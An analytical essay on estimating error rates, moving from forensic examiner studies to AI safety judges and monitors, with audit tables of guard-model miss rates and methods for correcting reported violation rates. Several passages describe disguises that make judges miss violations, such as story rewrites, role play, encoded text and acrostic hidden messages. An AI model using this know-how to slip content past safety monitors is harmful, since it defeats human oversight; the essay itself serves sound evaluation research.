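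Fingerprint examiners had seven possible verdicts, so Hendricks and Neumann used the Dirichlet distribution instead of the beta. They simulated the experiment a million times with different candidate rates rather than calculating the likelihood. They then estimated the real rates from the simulations, using a regression to adjust for differences between the simulated and observed counts.

The examiners in Ulery's study made six false identifications in 5,543 non-matching pairs, or 0.11%. The reanalysis estimates the rate at 0.15%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.48%. The original method gave an interval from 0.04% to 0.24%. Hendricks and Neumann attribute the wider intervals to the dependence between verdicts by the same examiner.

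Variation among examiners cannot fully explain the wide interval. Examiners correctly identified an estimated 31.8% of matching pairs, with an interval from 20.6% to 43.0%, or about 11 percentage points either way. Even if examiners varied as much as possible, so that each one identified either all the matching pairs or none, a sample of 169 would determine the average to within about 7 points. At least some of the extra width must come from the approximate method.

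The individual estimates mostly move toward the group average, as expected with partial pooling. Examiner 157 made 14 false exclusions (the fingerprint term for false eliminations), the most of anyone. This examiner's estimated rate of 11.2% is the highest in the group but below the observed rate. Examiner 28 made one false identification. With about 33 non-matching pairs per examiner, one error is a rate of roughly 3%, which the reanalysis reduces to 0.42%.

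Examiner 63 is the exception, with two false identifications but an estimate of only 0.06%. Hendricks and Neumann suggest that this examiner may have been unlucky, since the examiner's other verdicts looked cautious, or that their model may be too coarse. An exact fit of their model would apply the partial-pooling formula separately to each kind of verdict. Two errors would then give a higher estimate than one, unless examiner 63 had judged far more non-matching pairs than examiner 28. The approximation used to fit the model is therefore a more likely cause of the low estimate than bad luck, and a laboratory should not use these estimates to decide which examiners need retraining. Hendricks and Neumann also report little success in predicting which examiners were error-prone.

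### What counts as an error?

In the FBI/Ames study, examiners called 65% of non-matching bullets inconclusive, against 20% of matching ones. Chumbley and colleagues count these verdicts in the total but never as errors. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, list four ways to count them, two of which they take from a 2020 paper by Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas. Applied to all the bullet verdicts in the study, the four give very different pooled error rates:

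| Inconclusive verdicts count as | False identifications | False eliminations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Neither (left out of the total) | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Half an error | 33% | 13% |
| An error | 66% | 23% |

The choice between these methods matters far more than the choice between a binomial and a beta-binomial model. The beta-binomial model cannot help choose a method, because someone has to decide which verdicts are errors before fitting it. Someone has to make the same decision when an AI judge answers "unsure" or gives a verdict that the software cannot read.

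Chumbley and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that a gun does not always leave enough marks on a bullet to support a conclusion. In that case, "inconclusive" is the right answer. Many participants also said that they would normally have the gun and could fire more test shots. One wrote that they were reluctant to eliminate a bullet even when very confident that it came from a different gun.

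The objection is that this method rewards examiners for avoiding difficult comparisons. An examiner who called everything inconclusive would have a perfect score. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) recommends a procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration suggests for medical tests. The procedure calculates the error rates twice, treating every inconclusive verdict first as an identification and then as an elimination. For cartridge cases in the FBI/Ames study, this gives a false-identification rate between 0.92% and 51.4% and a false-elimination rate between 1.76% and 25.6%.

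These ranges are too wide to be of much use. Narrower estimates are possible because examiners could say which way an inconclusive comparison leaned. On non-matching bullets, 268 inconclusive verdicts leaned towards a match. Counting those, but no other inconclusive verdicts, as errors gives a false-identification rate of 10%. On matching bullets, 36 inconclusive verdicts leaned towards a non-match, and counting them in the same way gives a false-elimination rate of 5.5%. Both figures depend on examiners having used the categories consistently with one another, which they may not have done.

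Luby and Kadane ask how much inconclusive verdicts depend on the examiner and how much on the item. If two of eight examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six never do, the difference lies with the examiners. If all eight call the same item inconclusive and no others, it lies with the item. Luby and Kadane give each examiner and each item a separate tendency towards a definite verdict, and compare how much the two sets of tendencies vary. They then treat the examiners' share of the variance as the share of inconclusive verdicts that are failures.

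A separate analysis covered the examiners who had eliminated at least one item based on fine marks. In this group, differences between examiners accounted for 87% of the variance on non-matching bullets, which gives a "failure rate" of 50.7%. In the fingerprint study, differences between examiners accounted for 20% of the variance on non-matching pairs, and the failure rate was 4.2%.

The comparison suggests that fingerprint examiners agree much more about which items are too difficult. The failure rates are harder to accept, because if all examiners were equally overcautious, they would not vary, and none of their inconclusive verdicts would count against them. The method is also unstable for the firearms examiners who never eliminated anything on fine marks. Their failure rate on non-matching bullets is 26% using the observed percentages and 99.5% using the statistical model.

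Many of those examiners may simply have been following rules. The FBI does not let its own examiners eliminate a bullet based on fine marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model, and other laboratories may have similar policies. Baldwin and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Of their 218 examiners, 96 never used "inconclusive" on their ten non-matching sets and 45 used it on all ten. If everyone had been equally likely to use it, about four examiners would never have used it and none would have used it on all ten. According to Cuellar and colleagues, the 2020 paper by Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas also found that use of "inconclusive" may vary with regional norms for training and reporting.

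We can infer little about skill from a pattern like this. Smith and Wells (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a large set of cartridge-case verdicts. They found that examiners were very unlikely to make either kind of error but strongly biased against declaring a true non-match.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Monson, Smith and Bajic (2022) say in *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* that they designed the FBI/Ames study to give a representative estimate of how examiners who testify in court perform. But the participants were volunteers who had to belong to the examiners' professional association and work for an accredited public laboratory in the United States.

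In *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2023), Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts who had been involved in court cases. Only 38% were both members of the association and public employees. Experts outside accredited laboratories may well make more errors. If so, the published error rates are too low for the profession as a whole. No one has tested the excluded experts, so the size of any difference is unknown.

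Missing answers could also make the rates too low, if examiners skipped the comparisons they would have got wrong. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that examiners left about 35% of bullet comparisons unanswered over the whole study, and at least 18% of those with non-matching bullets in the accuracy round. They simulated a study in which examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The observed false-identification rate was 0.7%, as in the real study, but the true rate was 3.6%.

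Khan and Carriquiry offer the 3.6% only as an illustration, and data that the FBI later released make it implausible for this study. Every false identification came from an examiner who answered all of the assigned items. The other examiners, 59 by Luby and Kadane's count, answered half of the items, returning one packet instead of two. They judged roughly 590 non-matching bullets without a false identification. For the true rate to be 3.6%, they would have had to make about 100 false identifications in the packets they did not return.

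(The released data also explain why the beta-binomial mean for bullets is below the pooled rate. Examiners who returned two packets made all the false identifications, and the model gives them less extra weight than the pooled rate does.)

Missing answers may be a bigger problem in other studies. In *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, Khan and Carriquiry (2023) adjusted published results for missing answers. They found that error rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4%, or over 28% if inconclusive verdicts count as missing answers. They do not present their models as a solution, because researchers who run such studies rarely release the data needed to check why answers are missing.

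Examiners may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Houston's forensic laboratory has mixed mock cases into its routine work since 2015. *Blind testing in firearms* reports no unsatisfactory results among 570 determinations up to June 2021, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. Nicholas Scurich and colleagues later found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to say "inconclusive" in mock cases they had recognised as tests, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026).

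This evidence is thin because only three of 11 examiners recognised the tests, the laboratory's director doubts that the result applies nationally, and the journal has opened an investigation after complaints about the paper. Scurich's team also notes that examiners in a 2022 survey reported that about 20% of their casework verdicts were inconclusive, compared with over 50% in studies. But a different mix of items could explain that gap. Examiners in the FBI/Ames study called 20% of matching bullets inconclusive, so a caseload made up mostly of true matches would produce about the same figure even if examiners behaved the same way in casework as in studies.

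### Differences between guns

Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of firearms examiners and concluded that their error rates remain unknown. They list five flaws: inadequate sample sizes, unrepresentative samples, the treatment of inconclusive verdicts, invalid confidence intervals and missing data. Both sides of the dispute have an interest in the outcome. The FBI paid for the FBI/Ames study and employs three of its authors, while one of Cuellar's co-authors has worked as an expert witness for the defence.

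FBI researchers replied to other critics twice in 2023, first in *Authors' response to Gutierrez et al*. In the second reply, *Authors' response*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) reject Cohen's kappa as a standard for judging whether examiners agree when they repeat a comparison. Their argument concerns consistency and does not affect the estimated error rates.

The objection to the confidence intervals applies to the beta-binomial model because, in the FBI/Ames analysis, the model allows error rates to vary between examiners but not between guns. Chumbley and colleagues acknowledge that the type of gun and the order of firing also seem to affect errors. They therefore call their results approximate, but they think differences between examiners are probably the largest source of dependence.

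Results differed by pistol, although all 27 in the study were Berettas of the same model. Cuellar and colleagues report that examiners made eliminations in 26% to 86% of comparisons of non-matching cartridge cases, depending on the pistol. When the cartridge cases matched, examiners rated 0% to 62% of comparisons as hard, again depending on the pistol.

When Cuellar and colleagues allowed for differences between guns, their 95% interval for false identifications of cartridge cases reached at least 18%, while the beta-binomial interval has an upper limit of 1.57%. Their calculation uses the number of guns, the estimated error rate and the study design, but not how strongly the errors clustered by gun. The result is close to the 18.5% upper limit (1 − 0.025^(1/18)) one would get from 18 independent pairs of guns with no errors, if every examiner always gave the same verdict on a given pair.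 Examiners disagreed far more than this assumes, so 18% is best read as a worst case. A realistic upper limit lies between 1.57% and 18%, and finding it would take a model in which both examiners and guns vary.

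## How much do AI safety judges differ, and what plays the part of the examiner?

Chumbley and colleagues could treat their 173 volunteers as a sample of firearms examiners. AI safety judges don't form a comparable profession. One product can run with many prompts, model versions and thresholds, and any of these could define a separate examiner. The choice matters because recent audits have found large differences in judges' error rates.

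### Miss rates in recent audits

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four freely available judges on the same 100 language model responses, half of them violations. The responses came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get harmful help from a model, and the majority verdict of three human annotators decided which were violations. A language model also rewrote each response as a bullet list, as a news report and as a story. The rewriting barely changed people's judgments, with new human labels matching the original ones at least 99% of the time.

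| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |

On the original responses, the judges missed 1, 2, 6 and 25 of the 50 violations, a spread too wide to be due to chance. Their false alarms (6, 6, 11 and 5 out of 50) vary no more than expected if all four judges had the same false-alarm rate. A developer who compared only false alarms would have ranked ShieldGemma first, although it missed half of the violations.

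The story style tripled the HarmBench judge's misses, from 6 to 18. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is weaker evidence, because five verdict changes would all be in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. The three judges that missed more violations in story form also raised fewer false alarms, so they seem to have become more lenient overall, as they would with higher thresholds. The bullet list changed each judge's misses by at most one.

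*Who Judges the Judges?* found much higher miss rates when it tested seven judges on Chinese responses to disguised requests. The disguises included role play, encoded text and scrambled sentences. About 7,000 of the 35,000 responses were violations.

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counts as a violation | 40% | 15% |
| MD-Judge | 53% | 8% |
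| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counts as acceptable | 55% | 7% |
| PolyGuard | 57% | 69% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 8% |
| NeMo Guard | 74% | 6% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 3% |

WildGuard had the lowest miss rate in the English test and the highest in the Chinese one. The two tests differ in language, in how well the requests hide their purpose and in what counts as a violation, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the change in rank. The labels also differ in quality. Other language models supplied most of the Chinese labels, and human experts checked only samples, so some of the apparent misses may be labeling mistakes.

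PolyGuard flagged 69% of the acceptable responses but only 43% of the violations, so reversing all its verdicts would have made it more accurate. It may have been reacting to the requests rather than the responses. When a request told the model to play an unrestricted character, PolyGuard flagged nearly every acceptable response, including refusals. It missed most violations that hid a message in the first characters of successive lines, where the request looks like a word game. The other six judges missed most of those violations too.

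Error rates by harm category are harder to interpret. On the disguised requests, every judge except PolyGuard disagreed with the reference labels on 14% to 24% of responses in each category. But only about 20% of the responses were violations, so a judge that passed every response would have disagreed with the labels about as often.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a clearer contrast between categories when they asked six language models whether the requests themselves were safe. For requests about violence and crime, no judge called more than 7% safe. For requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share called safe ranged from 13% to 81% across judges. Part of this range arises because judges could also answer "dual use", which the judge at 13% chose for most of the requests. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so these figures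 measure disagreement between judges and can't be used as miss rates.

A single judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate can also differ greatly. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI office assistants that answer emails and remember earlier ones. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was given a prompt listing kinds of violation, such as leaking private information. A human annotator found 177 violations among 855 replies. The judge missed two of them (1.1%) and raised false alarms on 112 of the 678 acceptable replies (16.5%).

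The false alarm rate varied widely between settings, even though the model and prompt were the same. The published precision figures imply rates of about 17% for a simulated medical practice, 29% for a simulated university registrar and 1% for real emails from the energy company Enron. A common mistake was to treat a person's own data as somebody else's. In one case, a student asked about graduating and the assistant replied with that student's record, which the judge flagged as a leak.

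### Fitting the model to four judges

The four miss rates from the English test show what happens when we apply the beta-binomial model to a handful of products. The method of moments gives the following:

- The mean miss rate is (2% + 4% + 12% + 50%)/4 = 17%.
- The variance of the four rates, dividing by three, is 0.0503.
- If all four judges missed 17% of violations, the variance would be 0.17 × 0.83/50 = 0.0028.
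- The design effect is the ratio of the two variances, about 17.8, so ρ ≈ 16.8/49 ≈ 0.34 and s ≈ 1.9.

This ρ is about three times the value implied by the firearms examiners' false identifications of bullets. The standard error of the mean is 11 percentage points, so the 200 verdicts estimate the mean about as precisely as 11 independent ones would. The usual 95% interval for a mean of four values would run from −19% to 53%.

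The fitted distribution is no more helpful for predicting how a fifth judge would perform. It gives a 27% chance that the judge misses fewer than 1% of violations and an 11% chance that it misses more than half. Partial pooling has almost no effect either, because s is 1.9, which gives the group mean only as much weight as about two extra violations.

The mean and ρ also depend heavily on which judges are in the group, so there is no single value of either for safety judges in general. Without ShieldGemma, the mean falls to 6% and ρ to 0.03. The seven judges in the Chinese test, with Qwen3Guard at its more lenient setting, give a mean of 58% and a ρ of about 0.08.

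(The calculation treats each judge's 50 violations as a separate sample. In fact all four judges read the same 50, which needs a different model.)

### Why four products are not a sample from a profession

A sample of examiners is useful because we can use it to learn about untested examiners. Eiras and colleagues chose their four judges for being recent, open-source and in common use, rather than drawing them at random from a larger list. The 17% is therefore an average of those four judges, and we have little reason to expect the next judge to resemble them.

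The judges are not exchangeable either, because what we know about them gives us different expectations of the four before we see any results. The HarmBench judge comes from a project that also supplied some of the test items, which could give it an advantage. Eiras and colleagues point out that the developers of the other three released them after the data set and may have trained them on it or on similar data.

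Operators can use the results to pick the best judge, so the 17% average matters little to them. The average over examiners matters more to courts, which usually hear from whichever examiner worked on the case.

The 173 firearms examiners were not a random sample either, since they were volunteers. But they had similar training and did the same job, so their errors give at least a rough idea of their colleagues' errors. For safety judges, it may be better to test every product that an operator might use. *AICompanionBench* tested 20 judge models on the same conversations. If every candidate is tested, nobody needs a distribution to describe the untested ones, although partial pooling can still reduce the effect of luck on each estimate.

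The alternative is to look for something inside or around a judge that one can sample.

### Prompt wordings as examiners

A developer can word one safety policy in many ways. The population is then every reasonable wording of the policy, and the model estimates how much the miss rate depends on the wording. If a developer generates 100 wordings by a fixed procedure and doesn't know which will work best, they can plausibly be treated as exchangeable, but they represent only the wordings that procedure can produce.

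Developers rarely choose a wording at random. A developer may try 20 wordings and keep the one with the fewest misses, but that low count is partly luck. Partial pooling corrects for this if the fit includes all 20 results. If the developer reports only the lowest count, readers can't make the correction.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, applied this approach to AI models that answer test questions. They used existing tables that record whether a model answered each question correctly under each of 100 or more prompts. Each prompt played the part of an examiner, and the count was the number of questions the model answered correctly under that prompt.

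They hid most of each table, leaving as few as 300 answers. With 100 prompts, that is an average of three per prompt. They then fitted a mixture of one to four beta distributions, choosing the number with a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. To measure the error in the estimated distribution of prompt scores, they lined it up with the full table's distribution from the worst prompt to the best and averaged the gaps.

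The main comparison was with pIRT, which is based on item response theory from educational testing and gives every prompt and every question its own effect. A second version, X-pIRT, also uses information about the text of the prompts and questions. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when each method used 300 answers.

| Benchmark | Beta mixture | pIRT | X-pIRT |
|---|---|---|---|
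| MMLU | 3.68 | 8.53 | 5.90 |
| BBH | 5.25 | 8.67 | 3.70 |
| LMentry | 6.58 | 8.91 | 5.51 |

The beta mixture had a smaller error than pIRT on all three benchmarks at every amount of data, by 46% on average. The comparison looks fair, since Maia Polo also led the work that introduced pIRT. X-pIRT did better than the mixture on BBH at every amount of data and on MMLU with 900 or more answers, so a prompt's content can help predict how well it works.

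These benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and simple language tasks, and none of their answers are safety verdicts. Tironi and colleagues also assume that a prompt's answers are independent and equally likely to be correct, although some questions are harder than others. The method still did well in a comparison of the spread of prompt scores, but that comparison did not test whether intervals for the mean were wide enough.

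The saving would also be less useful for a safety judge. Tironi and colleagues reduce the number of times someone has to run the model, but for a safety judge the scarce resource is labelled violations. A developer with 50 of them can usually run 100 wordings on all 50, which takes 5,000 calls. That would measure each wording's miss rate on those 50 violations without estimating the hidden part of the table, but it would provide little evidence of how the wordings do on other violations.

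Repeated calls with the same wording are yet another possible unit, but they only show how far a judge's verdicts vary by chance.

### Can an updated judge borrow strength from its predecessor?

The past and future versions of one judge also form a population. They come in a known order, and developers release a new version because they expect it to be better in some way. Anyone who knows the order would expect the first and tenth versions to have different miss rates, so the versions are not exchangeable.

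It is more plausible to treat the changes between versions as exchangeable. Suppose the old version's miss rate p is well known. The new version's rate could come from a beta distribution with mean p and a standard deviation τ equal to the typical change from one version to the next. The formula for the variance of a beta distribution then gives

s = p(1 − p)/τ² − 1

This s is the number of violations the predecessor's record counts as. If the old version missed 10% of violations, s is 35 when updates typically change the miss rate by 5 percentage points, and 8 when they typically change it by 10. Collecting thousands more verdicts from the old version would not raise either number.

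Suppose the old version missed 50 of 500 violations, and the new one has missed 4 of 20. The answer depends on how much the two have in common:

| Assumption about the update | Estimated miss rate of the new version |
|---|---|
| It changed nothing, so the records can be merged | 10.4% |
| Typical change of 5 points | 13.6% |
| Typical change of 10 points | 17.1% |
| The old record is irrelevant | 20% |

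Estimating τ requires data from several earlier updates, with the versions before and after each update tested on the same kind of violations. An update can be an improvement overall and still miss more violations. For example, the second stage of Anthropic's monitor reduced false alarms but raised misses. The centre of the distribution may therefore need to move up or down.

Unlike a newly hired examiner, an updated judge can easily be tested on everything its predecessor was tested on. If the developer kept the 500 labelled violations, it can run the new version on all of them and has little need to borrow. Running both versions on the same violations also shows which verdicts changed. The retest is misleading if the developer used those violations to train or adjust the new version, since it may have learned the answers. Borrowing is most useful when the old violations are gone, when privacy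 rules prevent their reuse, or when the update responds to a new kind of violation with few examples.

### Operators with their own thresholds and policies

The companies that run judges, called operators, resemble the laboratories that employ forensic examiners. An auditor might want to know how often violations get through at a typical operator, including operators outside the audit. If the auditor knows nothing about the operators in advance, it may be reasonable to treat them as exchangeable.

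Two operators can get different miss rates from the same model outputs. Qwen3Guard can label a response "disputed" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". An operator that lets disputed responses through misses 55% of the violations in the Chinese test, while one that blocks them misses 40% but has more than twice as many false alarms. As with inconclusive verdicts in firearms studies, the error rate depends on how someone decides to treat the uncertain cases before counting the errors.

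Operators can also disagree about what a violation is. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most responses to requests in regulated fields unsafe because it judged advice in those fields inappropriate for a language model. Those flags are correct under a policy that bans such advice, but many are false alarms under one that allows general information with a warning.

The auditor can hold every operator to a common policy or judge each by its own. A common policy makes the miss rates comparable, but some "misses" will be content the operator deliberately allows. If the auditor uses each operator's own policy, every miss is a real failure, but the rates refer to different sets of violations. An operator with a narrow policy may have a low miss rate because it bans only what is easy to recognise. The beta-binomial model can fit either set of counts, but ρ will measure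 something different in each case.

Exchangeability is also doubtful when several companies run the same model. Their judges will tend to miss the same violations, so ten companies that share a model provide less information than ten that use different ones. And if only a few companies matter to the auditor, examining each one makes more sense than estimating a distribution.

### Prompts within versions within operators

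A simple beta-binomial model with one group per judge configuration combines all the differences between configurations into a single ρ. An operator cannot tell from ρ whether changing the prompt would help or whether the problem is the judge's underlying model.

A nested model separates the sources. Suppose each operator runs its own versions and each version has its own prompts. The model describes the log-odds of a miss, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1:

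log[p/(1 − p)] = m + (operator effect) + (version effect) + (prompt effect)

Here m is the overall average. Each type of effect has its own normal distribution with mean zero, and the model estimates three standard deviations, one for each level.

The structure matters most for the uncertainty of the average. Take three operators with two versions each and ten prompts per version, which makes 60 configurations. Suppose the three types of effect have the same variance v, and each configuration has read so many violations that luck hardly matters. The variance of the estimated average is then

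v/3 + v/6 + v/60 ≈ 0.52v

Treating the 60 configurations as independent would give a variance of 3v/60 = 0.05v and a standard error less than a third of the correct one. Testing 100 prompts per version instead of ten would reduce the correct standard error by only about 1.5%, because there would still be only three operators.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework of this kind for AI tests, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its main example groups repeated answers by question, questions by narrow topic, and topics by broader field. The paper lists prompts and model families as other sources of variation the framework could include. Partial pooling at each level is meant to keep estimates stable when there are fewer than 20 results per test.

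*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to graders. Its hierarchical model places each grader in one of two groups, human or automated. Each group has its own average and spread, and the model partially pools estimates within each group. An analyst can then ask whether automated graders are generally stricter than people, and whether a particular one is unusual. All the examples use simulated scores, so they show what the method can detect but not how real graders behave.

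Some evidence suggests that the extra structure is worthwhile. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four ways of calculating uncertainty and finds that those which ignore the structure give biased estimates and can suggest differences between models that do not exist. It also notes that AI evaluators rarely use hierarchical models. The US standards agency NIST concludes more cautiously in its report AI 800-3 that such models give similar estimates of accuracy to simpler methods and estimate uncertainty more efficiently, provided that they are well specified. They depend on more assumptions, though analysts can check some of these against the data. Both comparisons are about how well models do on benchmarks, and neither measures a safety judge's miss rate.

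Strict nesting does not hold when several operators run the same version. Those operators then share a version effect, which makes the model a crossed one. This is probably the normal case for open-weight judges such as Llama Guard, which any company can download.

### Adding known differences to the model

Judges that are not exchangeable may become so once the model accounts for what is known about them. If strict thresholds are the only known difference between two groups of configurations, the analyst can add the threshold as a covariate, a variable that shifts the mean rate:

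log[μ_j/(1 − μ_j)] = b₀ + b₁x_j

Here x_j is 1 for a configuration with a strict threshold and 0 otherwise. Configuration j's miss probability still comes from a beta distribution, now with mean μ_j and concentration s. The configurations only need to be exchangeable within each group, and s describes the differences that the covariate doesn't explain.

Blocking disputed responses lowers Qwen3Guard's odds of a miss from 1.20 to 0.66, which corresponds to b₁ ≈ −0.6. Fitting a model to many judges would give one average effect of strictness.

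The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* post includes a beta-binomial model with a covariate, though not for safety judges. The data are success rates of four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, and the covariate is reasoning effort. The language models solved some tasks every time and others never, which is far more variation than a binomial model allows. The beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial model with the same covariate.

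In the model, a covariate has the same effect for every judge unless the analyst adds an interaction. Rewriting responses as stories multiplied the odds of a miss by about 4 for the HarmBench judge, 2.3 for ShieldGemma and nearly 7 for WildGuard, but halved them for Llama Guard 3. A model with a single style effect would predict more misses for all four. However, the figures for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 rest on very few misses, and four judges are too few to estimate how much the effect of style varies.

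Another possible covariate is whether a judge and the model it evaluates come from the same developer. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) analyses comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers. It estimates a same-family effect of 0.41 on the log-odds scale, which raises the odds of choosing a related model's answer by about half. The paper gives no interval for this estimate, and preferring an answer is different from overlooking a violation. If safety judges have a similar bias, a miss rate measured on one company's model will not apply to another's. More data from the same pairing would make the estimate more precise but no more applicable to the other company's model.

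Covariates and judge effects can also show whether disagreement is random or systematic. In one of Dubois and colleagues' simulations, the graders mostly ranked the answers alike but used different standards. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance, but agreement was much higher after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores.

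Something similar may explain the alpha of −0.04 that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found for six safety judges. If five judges had called every response safe and Claude Haiku 4.5 had called 78% of them unsafe, pairs of judges would have agreed 74% of the time on average, the figure they reported. So one judge with a stricter policy could produce most of the disagreement. A model with an effect for each judge would estimate how strict each one is, but someone would still have to decide which standard is right before counting any verdict as a miss.

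## How are missed violations found, and how do miss rates correct a reported violation rate?

Most of the miss rates so far come from test sets in which every item had a label, whatever the judge's verdict. In everyday use, reviewers mostly read what the judge flagged, so they learn which flags were false alarms but generally don't see the violations it missed.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. If only patients with a positive screening test have a biopsy, nobody finds the cancers the test missed, so the test seems to catch every cancer.

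Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work and flags 500. Reviewers read those 500 and confirm 400 as violations. The monitor's precision is 80%, and its 100 false alarms are about 0.1% of the acceptable transcripts, provided that violations are rare among the unflagged transcripts. But because the reviewers read only flagged transcripts, they would find no misses even if the monitor had failed to flag thousands of violations.

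A model of how judges differ cannot fill this gap. If reviewers checked ten monitors in the same way, they would record no misses for any of them, and a beta-binomial model would estimate a miss rate close to zero for each.

A beta-binomial model can produce narrow intervals that miss the true value, as a simulation of user feedback shows. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studied ratings of chatbot answers, not safety verdicts. In its simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. About 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the ratings were positive. A beta-binomial model with a separate rate for each topic raised the estimate to just 36%. Over 50 simulations, its 95% intervals were typically about 6 percentage points wide, and none contained the true value.

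Another version of the model used priors on how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Its intervals contained the true value all 50 times, but they were about 40 points wide. The priors were also close to the values Morandi and Viswanathan had used to generate the data, and an operator could not count on having priors that accurate. The extra information had to come from outside the ratings. For a safety judge, the most direct source of such information is the items it did not flag.

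### Labelling a sample of what the judge passed

Suppose the reviewers also read 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from the 99,500 that the monitor passed, and find two violations. The calculation is short:

- The share of violations among unflagged transcripts is 2/1,000, or 0.2%.
- The estimated number of misses is 0.2% of 99,500, or 199.
- The estimated miss rate is 199/(199 + 400), or 33%.

The reviewers have to scale up the two misses before comparing them with the 400 catches. If they merged all 1,500 labelled transcripts without scaling, they would count two misses among 402 violations and report a miss rate of 0.5%.

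The 33% miss rate is very uncertain because it rests on only two violations found in 1,000 unflagged transcripts. The exact 95% interval for 2/1,000 is 0.024% to 0.72%, or 24 to 717 misses, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 64%. Finding 20 violations in 10,000 unflagged transcripts would narrow this range to between 23% and 43%.

A small sample can also make a poor monitor look perfect. If there are 199 misses, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 13% chance of containing none, and the estimated miss rate would be zero. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep the sample small, because they are less likely to find a miss.

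Webber worked on document retrieval, where lawyers must find the relevant documents among millions and need to know how many they missed. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, a miss rate of 75%. The searchers check 100 of the 2,000 documents returned and 100 of the 100,000 not returned. Over many repetitions, their estimate of the miss rate averages 69%. The estimate is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it can be too low on average even though both samples are random.

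The interval that Webber recommends uses the beta-binomial distribution to describe how many relevant documents remain among those nobody has read, given the number found in the sample, rather than to describe differences between evaluators. In tests on simulated collections, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while the common normal approximation often did not. For the 100,000 transcripts, Webber's method gives a miss rate between roughly 10% and 61%. This interval is a little narrower than the exact one, which tends to be wider than necessary.

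### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Most judges produce a score as well as a verdict, and a transcript that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a violation than one near zero. Reviewers can therefore read a larger share of the transcripts near the threshold, as long as they know each transcript's chance of selection. Each violation they find then counts as one divided by that chance.

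Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged transcripts have scores near the threshold. Reviewers read 200 of these at random (one in 10) and 800 of the other 97,500 (about one in 122). If they find 15 violations near the threshold and none elsewhere, each counts as 10, so the estimate is 150 misses and a miss rate of 27%. Without the weights, the estimate from 15 violations in 1,000 transcripts would be 1,490 misses and a miss rate of 79%.

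This helps more when the score predicts misses well. If 150 of the 199 misses were near the threshold, the standard error of the estimated number of misses would fall from 141 to 85. A simple random sample would need about 2,700 transcripts to reach the same standard error.

The low-scoring transcripts cause most of the remaining uncertainty. One violation among the 800 would count as 122 misses and raise the estimated miss rate from 27% to 40%. Although reviewers find little in these transcripts, skipping them would leave out of the estimate any violations the monitor rated most likely to be acceptable. Weighting could not correct for this, because those transcripts would have no chance of being selected.

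A second judge can provide better sampling groups than the monitor's own score, because it may flag violations that the monitor misses completely. Webber notes that when several searches cover the same collection, the overlaps between their results form natural groups for sampling. For safety judges, one such group would be the transcripts that the second judge flagged but the monitor passed.

### Correcting a reported violation rate

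Developers often report the share of a model's outputs that a judge flagged as if it were the share that are violations. The two differ because misses lower the reported rate and false alarms raise it. Write θ for the true violation rate, r for the reported rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share 1 − m of the violations and a share f of everything else:

r = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f

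Expanding the right-hand side gives r = f + θ(1 − m − f), and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (r − f)/(1 − m − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge flags 5% of responses and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The true violation rate then depends on the miss rate:

| Miss rate | True violation rate |
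|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 19% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 10.3% |

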